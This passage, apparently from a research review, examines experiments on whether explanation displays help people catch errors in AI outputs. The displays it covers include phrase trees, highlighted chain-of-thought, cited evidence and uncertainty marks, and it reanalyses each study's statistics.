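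On digits, ACD performed about the same as the other methods. On ImageNet, students beat chance only with ACD, but its lead over the other methods was only suggestive, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.15. If these came from the one-sided test the researchers used for the film reviews, a two-sided test would roughly double them. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, repeat that ACD "substantially outperforms" the other methods on ImageNet and leave out the p-values.

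The design also removed any benefit from catching errors. Each comparison used one example that only the first model got right and one that only the second got right, so a student who spotted every wrong prediction would have found one error per model and had no reason to prefer either. This was a sensible way to make the students rely on the explanations, but it means the results don't measure detection rates.

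The students may have noticed disorder, since randomly shuffling a model's weights could make its explanations look messy, and a tree might make the mess easier to see. A model that has learned a consistent but false rule could still produce a tidy tree.

### Trust in predictions that were correct

The same students ranked the four kinds of explanation by how much each made them trust the model. ACD did best on film reviews and ImageNet (p below 0.005 against every other method). Its average rank on ImageNet was 3.5, where 4 was the best. On digits it beat only occlusion.

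Every prediction in this part was correct, and the survey told the students that they were seeing results "only from the good model", so trust was the right response. Without wrong outputs, this part could not measure how often students detect errors. An explanation that made every output more convincing, including the wrong ones, could have earned the same ranking.

Tsang and colleagues also left out wrong predictions. They showed 60 crowd workers two explanations of a model's prediction about a film review. One came from LIME, a method that estimates each word's influence by fitting a simple additive formula to the model's outputs on altered versions of the text. The other was nearly the same but gave a joint score to one group of interacting words, such as "absolutely" and "no" in "The movie makes absolutely no sense." Little else about the display changed, which makes this an unusually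 clean comparison of units.

Five workers judged each of 40 sentences, and the majority favoured the explanation with the interaction for 26 of them (65%). Tsang and colleagues report p = 0.029. An exact calculation gives 0.04 for a one-sided test in favour of interactions and 0.08 for a two-sided test, so the evidence for even a preference is modest.

The choice of sentences probably helped the interactions too. The researchers used only sentences where the group's score had the opposite sign to the word scores it replaced, which is where word scores look most misleading. They also excluded misclassified sentences because explanations of a misbehaving model can be hard to interpret. That was reasonable for comparing displays, but overseers need explanations most when the model is wrong.

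### Scores that do not depend on the rest of the sentence

Jin and colleagues objected that ACD's score for a phrase partly depends on the words around it. In the unit described earlier, if the rest of the text contributes −3 instead of −1, the group's share of the constant drops from three quarters to one half, and its score falls from 3.6 to 3.4 even though the group is the same. A tree should show what happens when two phrases join, which is harder to see if each phrase's score already includes some effect of the other.

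Their sampling-and-occlusion method (SOC) replaces the surroundings. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", a small language model proposes other words that could stand around it. For each version, SOC compares the classifier's score with "very" present and with "very" hidden, and then averages the differences:

φ(p) = average over sampled contexts of [s(text with p) − s(text with p hidden)]

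Here p is the phrase and s is the classifier's score. Jin and colleagues resampled 10 neighbouring words and used 20 samples per phrase. The method works with any classifier because it needs only the outputs. But an average over many contexts describes how the model usually treats a phrase, so it could hide part of the cause if an unusual neighbour led to the mistake.

On a version of BERT trained to classify film reviews, SOC's phrase scores had a correlation of 0.66 with people's ratings of the same phrases, compared with 0.37 for ACD. This correlation is a doubtful measure of how well an explanation reveals mistakes. When a model misreads a phrase, an accurate explanation should disagree with the human rating, which lowers the correlation. Agreement was still a fair sign of quality on most reviews, since the classifier was right on 92% of them.

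Jin and colleagues then asked people to rank explanations by trust, following the procedure of Singh and colleagues. On film reviews, SOC ranked above ACD (p < 0.05) and a SHAP variant (p < 0.001). A related method clearly ranked first on a task of identifying relations between people and organisations in text, where the researchers again explained only correct predictions. All the explanations appeared as trees, so the rankings compare ways of scoring a phrase and don't show whether a tree is better than a flat list of words.

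### From small classifiers to language models

These methods explained the small classifiers of their time, which assigned a sentence or picture one of a few labels. Modern language models write long answers to long inputs, and many users can access them only through an interface that returns text. Boyle and colleagues point out that methods that depend on a model's internal structure no longer work in such settings, and that two later tree methods that don't depend on it still handled long inputs poorly.

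Recent work has largely solved the problem of finding interactions at this scale. *SPEX* (2025) searches for the few groups of inputs that matter most without testing every combination. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of model queries about tenfold by relying on the tendency of important groups to contain smaller important groups. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member from a top group were also among the strongest.

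Butler and colleagues tested how well their explanations predicted a model's output when parts of the input were hidden. The explanations needed about 200 interaction terms to stay accurate. Software can handle that many, but it is far too many for a person checking an answer. A usable display would have to drop most of them, and someone would have to test whether the remaining terms still exposed errors.

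Human studies of newer systems have mostly measured which explanations people prefer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked 88 machine-learning practitioners to choose between MExGen's sentence scores and its mix of sentences and phrases as explanations of news summaries. Of the practitioners, 56.2% chose the mix, which could be due to chance. The researchers had picked summaries without obvious errors, so this study also provides little evidence about error detection.

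*HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, September 2026) measured both preference and prediction. It describes a system that chooses whom a robot should address in a group conversation and what kind of remark it should make, while a language model writes the words. One version chose in stages, for example first between one person and the whole group, then between starting a topic and responding. A flat version made the whole choice at once. The hierarchy consists of decisions, not phrases, but the same question about nested explanations applies.

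Twenty people compared explanations of the two versions for four video clips each. They chose the hierarchical explanation 45 times, the flat one 23 times, and "both" or "neither" 12 times. But when they had to predict whom the robot would address and how, they did no better with hierarchical explanations than with flat ones or none. Nigro and colleagues suggest that the task was hard because several remarks were often plausible. Participants also made only 40 predictions with each kind of explanation, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

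No experiment appears to have compared how many errors two groups of people catch in a mix of right and wrong language-model answers when one group sees phrase trees and the other sees flat highlights.

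## Do highlights that support an answer hide its errors?

Highlights that support an answer can hide its errors. In the most direct test, people who saw an answer's evidence highlighted caught 55% of the wrong answers, while people who read the same answers without highlights caught 72%. But highlights made little difference in a study of tutoring. People also caught more errors when the evidence was a passage they would not otherwise have seen.

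The marks in these studies mostly have a different source from the word and phrase scores discussed so far. A language model or a search system picks out the facts that back up an answer and shows them to the reader. (Highlights can also mark where a model is unsure, which gives the reader quite different information.)

### How a model highlights its own evidence

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, introduced Highlighted Chain of Thought, a way of prompting a language model to link its reasoning to the question:

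1. The prompt gives the model eight worked examples that contain tags, and asks it to do the same.
2. The model repeats the question and puts numbered tags around the key facts.
3. It writes out its reasoning and answer, with matching tags around the phrases that use those facts.
4. Software turns the tags into coloured highlights, so a reader can trace a phrase in the answer back to the question.

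In the worked examples, a key fact is a phrase needed to answer the question. One trick puzzle asks how many pairs of lions there will be after 13 months if the first pair is "permanently infertile". A small model trained on highlighted answers used that phrase and correctly answered one pair, while the same model trained on ordinary answers did not use it and answered 8,192.

Tagging also raised the average accuracy of two larger models from 85.4% to 87.2% across 17 sets of test questions. But the model writes the tags as part of its answer, and a tagged fact may not have contributed to the conclusion in the way it appears to. When the researchers moved the tags in the example answers to random phrases, models still scored 1.2 points higher than with ordinary prompts.

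### Faster checking, fewer errors caught

Nguyen and colleagues then asked 63 students to judge 10 answers each. The questions tested arithmetic and reading comprehension, and half of the 120 answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and the others saw the same text without them. Students had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or look anything up. The identical wording and errors make this an unusually clean test of highlighting, but it does not compare units of different sizes.

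| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| Criterion, c | 0.45 | 0.11 |

The last two rows come from group averages, so they are only illustrative. The highlights very probably made students more willing to accept answers, since the difference in c is about three times its standard error. They may also have made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the difference in d′ is only about the size of its standard error.

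The drop on wrong answers is better established than the gain on right ones. A rough test based on the variation between students gives p ≈ 0.01 for the drop and p ≈ 0.4 for the gain.

The researchers counted an answer as rejected if the student ran out of time, which probably exaggerates the harm from highlights. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often and got credit for errors they had not found. Timeouts are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because about 38% of the wrong answers without highlights would have had to time out, and none of those with highlights. That seems too many when the average time was 62 seconds.

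The answers that fooled students suggest how the highlights misled them. One question asked how many field goals a kicker scored in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage mentioned two together and a third a couple of sentences later. The model highlighted the first two and answered "two". A student who checked only the highlighted facts would have found them all correct, because the model's error was leaving out the third field goal. In another case the model gave 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097, a mistake that highlighting the facts in the question cannot reveal.

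### Does it help that models are usually right?

Nguyen and colleagues point out that models give more right answers than wrong ones, so the benefit on right answers should count for more. They estimate overall accuracy with this formula:

P = M × H_right + (1 − M) × H_wrong

Here M is the share of the model's answers that are right, and the two H terms are the shares of right and wrong answers that people judge correctly. Highlights raise people's accuracy by 5.7 points on right answers but lower it by 17.4 points on wrong ones. They therefore raise overall accuracy only if the model is right more than 17.4 / (17.4 + 5.7) = 75% of the time. Most of the 17 question sets met that condition, and the researchers estimate an average gain of 3.3 points. They estimate a loss of 2.2 points on SpartQA, a set of spatial reasoning questions that the models often got wrong.

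The arithmetic is correct, but higher overall accuracy can come with more missed errors, as with interfaces A and B earlier. The table applies the students' rates to 1,000 answers, 900 of which are right.

| | With highlights | Without highlights | Accept everything unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 45 | 28 | 100 |
| Right answers rejected | 140 | 191 | 0 |
| Overall accuracy | 81.5% | 78.2% | 90% |

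Accepting every answer unread again has the highest accuracy, and it beats checking with highlights whenever the model is right more than 78% of the time. Checking with highlights therefore has the highest overall accuracy of these three options only when the model is right between 75% and 78% of the time.

For someone whose job is to catch errors, highlights trade 17 more missed errors for 51 fewer false alarms. They are worth having here if a missed error does less than about three times as much harm as a false alarm. When 99% of answers are right, that threshold rises to about 32 times. Highlights could therefore suit routine work with a very accurate model, but they are a bad choice where a single error could do serious damage. Nguyen and colleagues warn about over-trust in medicine, law and finance.

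Tagging reduces the number of errors people have to catch, which is a better defence of the method, but the average reduction is too small to offset the extra errors they miss with highlights. At the error rates of the two models above, a reader with highlights would miss 58 wrong answers per 1,000, compared with 41 from the ordinary model without them. Tagging would have to remove about 38% of the model's errors to make up the difference. It removed a much larger share on AQUA, a set of arithmetic problems, where one model's error rate fell from 19% to 4%.

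A simple way to keep the accuracy without the harm is to have the model write the tags, then remove them before anyone reads the answer. The students without highlights saw exactly this kind of text. At their detection rate, about 35 wrong answers per 1,000 would get through.

The time saving matters most when there are too many answers to check. At the students' speeds, a reader could check 76 answers an hour with highlights and 58 without. If 10% are wrong, the reader would catch about 4.2 errors an hour either way. Highlights would then not reduce the total number of errors caught, but only if the answers the reader has no time for would go unchecked.

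### Highlights and written reasoning

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights and written reasoning separately and together. Participants read a tutor's praise of a student and judged whether it was effective, meaning that it credited the student's effort instead of natural ability. GPT-4 labelled each example as effective or not, wrote a reason for its label, and highlighted the parts of the praise that met the standard.

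The 95 participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, an online recruitment site. Each participant judged 20 examples with each of five versions of the screen. The AI's label was wrong in 4 of every 20 examples.

| | Wrong labels followed: tutors | Wrong labels followed: Prolific | Right labels rejected: tutors | Right labels rejected: Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
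| Label only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Label and highlights | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Label and reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| All three | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

Nobody saw a label in the "No AI" version, so that row shows how often people made the same mistake as the AI, or a different one, on their own.

Highlights raised over-reliance by only about 1 point (p = .48), and the data are consistent with a true effect anywhere from a 2-point decrease to a 4-point increase. Written reasoning raised over-reliance by about 6 points on average (p = .004) and reduced the rejection of correct labels by about 3 points (p = .004).

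Pooling both groups gives a d′ between 0.35 and 0.44 for all four versions with AI. The criterion rises from 0.75 with the label alone to 0.93 with reasoning and 0.97 with all three. This calculation is also rough, but it suggests that written reasoning made people follow the AI more without helping them judge when to follow it.

The tutors resisted wrong labels more often than the Prolific group did, but they also rejected more correct ones. Their overall accuracy was lower (71.2% versus 74.7%), and both groups were less accurate than the AI (80%).

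It is unclear why highlights did so much less harm here than in the student experiment, but the type of error may be part of the reason. In 3 of the 4 wrong labels, the AI had called effective praise ineffective. Its highlights marked only what met the standard, so it probably had little to highlight in those cases.

Reading time may also matter. People spent 6 to 7 seconds on each example with the label alone and 11 to 13 seconds with highlights, so the highlights gave them more to look at. But Nguyen and colleagues' highlights made students faster, probably because the students read less of the unhighlighted text. If so, highlights are most dangerous when they let people skip the part that contains the error.

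### Are the most helpful highlights the most misleading?

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) compared highlights chosen by people with highlights computed from a model. The researchers divided 136 participants among nine displays. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, to questions about short passages. They told participants that all the answers and explanations came from an AI, although people had written some of them.

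Five of the displays concerned highlights:

| Display | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|
| Words chosen by integrated gradients | 81% |
| No highlights | 79% |
| Words chosen by a version of LRP | 73% |
| Words chosen by people | 72% |
| Only the answer highlighted | 72% |

These differences could be due to chance (p = .28), but with only 15 or 16 people per display, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The four displays with or without written explanations also did not differ reliably, ranging from 68% with ChatGPT's explanations to 77% with people's, with 73% for no explanation.

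Participants rated the highlights chosen by people 1.2 points more helpful on a five-point scale than those from integrated gradients, but judged no more accurately with them. Participants who found the explanations more helpful tended to judge less accurately (a correlation of −0.26), as did those who trusted the AI more (−0.38). Pafla and colleagues call this a dilemma because a good explanation is useful when the answer is right but can persuade people to accept a wrong one.

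That is plausible, but these correlations are weak evidence for it. Someone who notices that an answer is wrong will probably also rate its explanation as unhelpful, which would produce the same pattern even if the explanations had no effect. Distrust was also a good strategy in this experiment because half of the answers were wrong. Even so, participants were too trusting and rejected only 52% of the wrong answers (and 5% of the right ones).

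### When the evidence is new to the reader

Some of the best results for showing evidence come from *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), which tested a system that answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Seven groups of 75 crowd workers each judged 40 answers, half of them wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for rejecting. Some heard the answers from a synthetic voice, and others read them on a screen.

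| What workers got | Accuracy, heard | Accuracy, read |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.2% | not tested |
| Answer and the system's confidence | 68.1% | not tested |
| The same, plus one sentence of evidence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| The same, plus a paragraph of evidence | 70.4% | 77.6% |
| The same, plus a new sentence condensing the evidence | 71.3% | not tested |

This experiment did vary the size of the unit, and the better size depended on whether people heard it or read it. Listeners did better with a sentence than with a paragraph (p < 0.01). Readers did slightly better with a paragraph, but that difference could be due to chance. A listener cannot easily go back or skip ahead, so a long passage is harder to use. Listeners took no more time with the condensed sentence than with the original one but did worse with it, perhaps because it packed in too much information.

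Evidence also helped listeners catch errors. They accepted 40% of wrong answers when they heard only the answer and the confidence figure, and 34% when they also heard a sentence of evidence. With the evidence, they also accepted more right answers, so greater suspicion cannot explain the improvement. The averages imply that d′ rose from about 1.0 to 1.5. Readers accepted 32% of wrong answers with a sentence of evidence and 30% with a paragraph, but no group read only the answer and confidence figure, so it is hard to tell how much the evidence helped them.

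The choice of questions probably made the evidence look more useful than it would be in practice. González and colleagues removed cases where the system gave the right answer but cited irrelevant text, so in the remaining questions, irrelevant evidence was a reliable sign of a wrong answer.

Unlike the students, who could already see the whole question, these workers had little to check an answer against until they saw the evidence. This fits the earlier finding that even random fragments of a hidden text can help people correct a classifier. But new evidence can still mislead people. The system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents and cited a sentence describing him only as a Portuguese priest and friar. Many workers accepted the answer, but the correct one is Saint William of Perth. Of the questions that often fooled people, 60 to 65% had evidence of this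 kind, which made the answer plausible without confirming it.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested evidence and argument separately in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about conservation. About 30% were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's explanation of why the answer was right.

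| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The last row is calculated from the acceptance and accuracy figures, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The same calculation gives a d′ of 1.8 to 2.0 for all three groups, so the groups seem to have differed mainly in how readily they accepted answers. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance (p = .08), despite the large drop in errors caught with the model's explanation. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm.

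Judging from the averages, the paragraphs also led people to reject more right answers, about 16% compared with 9% for people with the full article. Short extracts can leave out what a reader needs to confirm an answer, especially when the answer summarises several parts of the text.

Explanations may be safer when people can check the evidence behind them. In a fact-checking experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), users could open two evidence passages for each claim, and 64% of users opened both every time. The explanations did not increase over-reliance, and users often used the passages to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

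People may look less carefully outside an experiment. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that citations, even random ones, raised people's trust in a chatbot's answers. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

Reading the evidence does not guarantee that people will catch an AI's errors either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its sources. A model chose relevant sentences to highlight in each source without being given the AI's answer, so the highlights could not favour that answer. The physicians had to rate whether each source supported the answer before they made a final decision.

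Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the AI was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, physicians who saw no support for the AI's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which answers seemed to have support, so a physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it in the source.

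Showing people arguments for more than one answer might help them notice when a model is wrong. In an exploratory analysis in *Confirmation bias* (2025), when the model's own guess was wrong, people who saw its arguments for both possible answers were more accurate than people who saw no arguments (p < .001).

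## Should doubt be marked on words, on steps or on the whole answer?

There is no good evidence that marking doubt on words, steps or the whole answer helps people catch more errors. Villavicencio and colleagues tested all three on the same medical answers and found no significant difference in accuracy. Marks on words made people agree with the model more often, and marks on reasoning steps made them check fewer outside sources. People did better in a later experiment where software had flagged every false sentence, so the accuracy of the marks may matter more than how much text each one covers. But accurate marks have not helped in every study.

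### Where the scores come from

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every candidate for the next token a probability. Villavicencio and colleagues calculated a word's uncertainty from the probabilities of the tokens the model chose:

u = 1 − exp[(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n]

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the word's n tokens, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a model writes "uncertainty" as "un", "certain" and "ty", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The logarithms are −0.693, −0.223 and 0, and their mean is −0.305. Since exp(−0.305) is 0.74, the word's uncertainty is 1 − 0.74, or 26%.

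The model had a 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 40% chance of writing those three tokens in a row, so a score based on that product would have been 60%. Taking the mean stops long words from looking doubtful just because they have more tokens. But it also dilutes a single doubtful token, which could hide a problem in a long drug name.

A true word can have a low probability because other words would do just as well. Before giving the moon's width, a model might assign "about", "roughly", "around" and "approximately" a probability of 25% each. Whichever it picks will have an uncertainty of 75%, though all four are fine. A false word can also have a high probability, especially when it follows from an earlier mistake. One answer in the medical study wrongly put the US approval of dupilumab for asthma after its approval for a sinus disease, then gave reasons for that order. Once the model had written "after",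 words that fitted the wrong order may have become quite likely.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also makes the point that readers can't tell directly from token probabilities whether a claim is true. Research on code had already found this problem. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 analysis that found no correlation between a model's confidence scores and actual programming errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues titled their study of AI code completions *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*.

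*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) reports that Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted the code that users were likely to edit. That is probably a better target than code to which the model assigned a low probability, because programmers have little reason to edit a line just because the model could have written it another way. Do and colleagues report that the highlights could help programmers find possible errors and make more focused edits. Users disliked a single score for the whole completion, which they found hard to interpret and unhelpful for finding errors.

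For steps and whole answers, Villavicencio and colleagues asked the model to state its uncertainty, from 0% to 100%. To get step scores, they had the model divide its answer into a central claim and several arguments for or against it. The model stated an uncertainty for each part, and the researchers adjusted these figures with an existing method. Unlike a token probability, a stated figure can reflect doubt about a claim however the model words it. However, models often overstate their confidence, including when they are wrong.

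### The same medical answers with doubt at three levels

The experiment had 192 participants, 48 in each of four groups. They had to have a degree, and none worked in medicine. Each answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch, after reading GPT-4o mini's answer to each one. Four of the model's eight answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search Google in a panel beside it.

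Everyone read the same text. One group saw no uncertainty marks, and a second saw a red bar with a percentage for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the claim and its arguments that showed the uncertainty of each. The fourth saw words shaded in red, darker for greater uncertainty, and could use a slider to hide the less uncertain ones.

| | No marks | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
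| Wrong answers rejected | 52.8% | 43.7% | 49.4% | 41.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 18.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 11.9% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Criterion, c | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

The last two rows, calculated from the group averages, suggest that word marks made people more willing to accept answers without changing how well they told right from wrong. Agreement with the model rose from 67.4% without marks to 73.0% with word marks, the only significant change in agreement. If 90% of answers were right, then for every 1,000 answers, word marks would let through about 11 more errors and prevent about 55 false alarms.

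One possible reason is that most words in a fluent answer have a high probability, so only a few are marked red. Readers may take the many unmarked words as a sign that the answer is sound. Some participants said the marks showed them where to look, while others called them "visual noise".

The averages in the table are not adjusted for differences between people and questions. The researchers' statistical model adjusts for both and estimates detection at 48.3% without marks and 42.7% with word marks, a gap about half the size of the one in the table. It also gives a slightly higher d′ for word marks (1.02) than for no marks (0.90), so the small differences between those two groups are weak evidence of a real effect.

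The d′ for whole-answer marks is low in both sets of figures (0.57 and 0.60). In the table, it differs from the d′ of the group without marks by about twice the standard error, but only if every judgement is treated as independent, and each person made eight. Villavicencio and colleagues also tested whether the marks changed the effect of the model's correctness on agreement, which is nearly the same as testing whether they changed d′. The result was not significant. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly either, ranging from 61.7% with whole-answer marks to 65.7% with none.

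With only four wrong answers in the study, one unusual question could also have a large influence on the detection rates.

### Fewer checks, but about as many errors caught

The clearest effect of step marks was that people checked outside sources less. They opened a link for 31.8% of answers with step marks and 55.7% without marks, and ran a search for 24.7% compared with 34.2%. People with step marks also said more often that they had based their decision on the AI's answer. One explained that the tool had already summarised the key information.

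The drop in checking did not clearly reduce detection, which was 49.4% with step marks and 52.8% without, or 48.1% and 48.3% in the statistical model. Perhaps the diagram helped people about as much as the searches would have, or perhaps the searches weren't much help. Many participants who checked still missed the errors, and one who reported careful web searches and high confidence got only half the questions right. Some of the AI model's links were broken or irrelevant. In work where outside sources are more useful, the same drop in checking could reduce detection more.

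Step marks and whole-answer marks both lowered people's confidence in their own answers, from 4.25 out of 5 without marks to 3.96 with step marks and 4.09 with whole-answer marks. Lower confidence was reasonable for people who were wrong about a third of the time, but it did not make them more accurate.

### Did people ignore a useful number?

The whole-answer percentages distinguished wrong answers from right ones better than people's use of them suggests. The model stated uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% for its four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of its four right answers. Someone who rejected every answer with an uncertainty of 55% or more would have caught three of the four errors and rejected at most one right answer. The people who saw these percentages caught 44% of the errors and rejected 23% of the right answers.

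Eight questions are too few to show that such a rule would work elsewhere, but the example does show that people may not benefit from a useful score if they don't know what to do with it. Some participants said they did not understand where the uncertainty figures came from. One treated 50% as a reason to check the answer thoroughly, although 50% uncertainty on a yes-or-no question means the answer is no more reliable than a guess.

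Other experiments have had better results with doubt about the whole answer. Do and Geyer describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" reduced over-reliance and improved people's judgements. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but…" was less effective. Wording can therefore matter even when both phrases apply to the whole answer.

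### What else changed with the unit

In the medical study, the scoring method and the display changed along with the unit on which doubt was marked. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this by saying that each unit has its own methods in practice.

Their own review of the field weakens that defence. It describes ways to combine token probabilities into a score for a reasoning step or a whole answer, so a study could use one scoring method at all three levels. The researchers did check by hand that the three versions of each answer expressed similar amounts of doubt. They also preferred stated uncertainty for steps because people in pilot studies found it easier to interpret. That is a good reason to use it in a product, but mixing scoring methods makes the effect of the unit harder to isolate.

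The comparison between steps and the whole answer is less confounded, because both used the model's stated uncertainty. But the displays still differed, since one group explored an interactive diagram and the other saw a single bar.

### Words and phrases in the same display

Do and colleagues varied how much text each mark covered while keeping the display the same. They ran two experiments with 104 IBM employees in each. Participants saw a question, an answer and a source text they were to treat as true. Colours from red to green, or numbers with coloured underlines, showed how well each part of the answer matched the source. The marks covered either short terms or whole phrases. When they covered phrases, one false term lowered the score of the whole phrase.

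Trust ratings went in opposite directions in the two experiments. In the first, people trusted the system more when terms were marked than when phrases were (3.54 against 3.25 out of 7). In the second, they trusted it more when phrases were marked (3.53 against 3.15). Both differences were significant. People in the second experiment also found the answer easier to check when phrases were marked (4.71 against 4.08), but the first experiment showed no such difference.

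The number of marks may explain the reversal. The answer in the first experiment, about Beyoncé's films, had only 10 marked terms, some of them short phrases such as "musical comedy". The answers in the second experiment had 17 and 39, nearly all single words. Do and colleagues suggest that so many marks overwhelmed people, and they recommend choosing the unit to suit the length of the answer. This seems sensible, although the two experiments also differed in their topics and in how the researchers calculated the scores.

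About 53% of participants in the first experiment preferred phrases and 27% preferred terms. In the second, colouring every phrase was the most popular of the six designs. Neither experiment measured whether people found the errors.

In an exploratory analysis, people who had rated the unmarked answer as accurate trusted the system less after seeing the marks, and people who had rated it as inaccurate trusted it more. Do and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust, but the highest initial ratings would tend to fall and the lowest to rise even if the marks had no effect. Only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had rated the answer as accurate.

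### Flags that are nearly always right

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested whether marks helped people avoid false information. They used GPT-5 to write fictional company documents and answers to questions about them. Many answers included a sentence that contradicted the documents, one that the documents did not support, or both. GPT-5 then checked every sentence against the documents, and the marks were based on its results.

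Twelve people each worked through 80 answers, 20 with each of four displays. They had five minutes per answer to complete three multiple-choice questions, and they could open the source documents. The simplest display had no marks. The next marked every suspect sentence in one colour, the third used separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences, and the most detailed added a short explanation of each mark.

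| | No marks | Suspect sentences marked | Type of error added | Explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions correct | 78.1% | 84.4% | 87.5% | 86.9% |
| About contradicted sentences | 70.1% | 80.0% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| About unsupported sentences | 72.1% | 80.0% | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| About correct content | 89.9% | 91.2% | 92.9% | 93.3% |
| Source openings per 20 answers | 9.3 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 9.1 |

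People answered quiz questions more accurately with each of the three marked displays than with the unmarked one (p < 0.001 for each). Most of the gain came on questions about false or unsupported sentences, and people did no worse on the rest. If the marks had only made people more suspicious in general, accuracy on correct content would probably have fallen, so the marks seem to have helped people tell correct sentences from false or unsupported ones. The experiment measured only quiz answers, so it doesn't show whether people would have rejected the model's answer.

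Adding the type of error to the marks may have helped a little more, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). Adding explanations brought no further measured gain (p = 0.84), although with 12 participants a real benefit could have gone undetected. Participants still tended to rank displays with more information as more useful, with explanations at the top. There was weak evidence that they opened the sources less often with explanations than with colours alone, which resembles the effect of the step diagram in the medical study.

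These marks were far more accurate than most would be in normal use. GPT-5 flagged all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 correct ones. Its task was easier than normal checking because it had written the material itself and had access to the relevant documents. Kamei and colleagues cite an earlier study of error detection in answers based on documents, which reported a score of 0.71 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

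The researchers then tested the effect of wrong marks. The same people worked through 20 more answers with separate colours for the two types of error, and the researchers reversed the verdicts for half of these answers. Accuracy was 78.6% where the marks were wrong and 90.0% where they were right (p = 0.04). People had scored 78.1% without marks in the main experiment, so wrong marks may have removed the benefit without making people much less accurate than they would have been unaided. This comparison is rough because the answers differed and this test always came last.

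All three marked displays in this study flagged whole sentences, so the results support using accurate flags but do not show whether flagging words or longer passages would have worked better.

### Marking false statements or removing them

Accurate marks were less successful in the experiment by Do and Geyer, who had 148 employees of their company each read four biographies written by ChatGPT. The biographies contained an average of 34 facts each, and about 43% of the facts were false. Human checkers had already labelled every fact, so the only errors in the marks were any the checkers had made. After each biography, participants judged whether one statement about the person was correct, and they could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

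| Version of the biography | Statements judged correctly | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 78% | 58% |
| False parts highlighted | 66% | 37% |
| True parts highlighted | 78% | 60% |
| False parts removed | 86% | 59% |
| False parts made vague | 90% | 56% |

People did worse with the false parts highlighted than with no marks, but the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12, by a rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads). They also opened Wikipedia less often, though not significantly so. Highlighting the true parts made no difference to accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues found a worse effect from highlighting supporting facts, which could make wrong answers look right.

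Accurate marks on errors did not help here, though they had helped in Kamei and colleagues' experiment. The number of marks may explain the difference, since Kamei and colleagues usually flagged one or two sentences, while nearly half the facts in these biographies were false. Kamei and colleagues' participants also practised on far more answers. Readers may also not have expected a system to display statements it considered false. Do and Geyer recall that users in the study of code completions wondered "why the AI was highlighting its own mistakes" and thought it should not show them.

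Removing the false parts or making them vague gave significantly better results than highlighting them. A vague version might replace Paris and 1950 with "another country in the 1950s". People also trusted the system more with either approach (3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.22 for the unmarked text).

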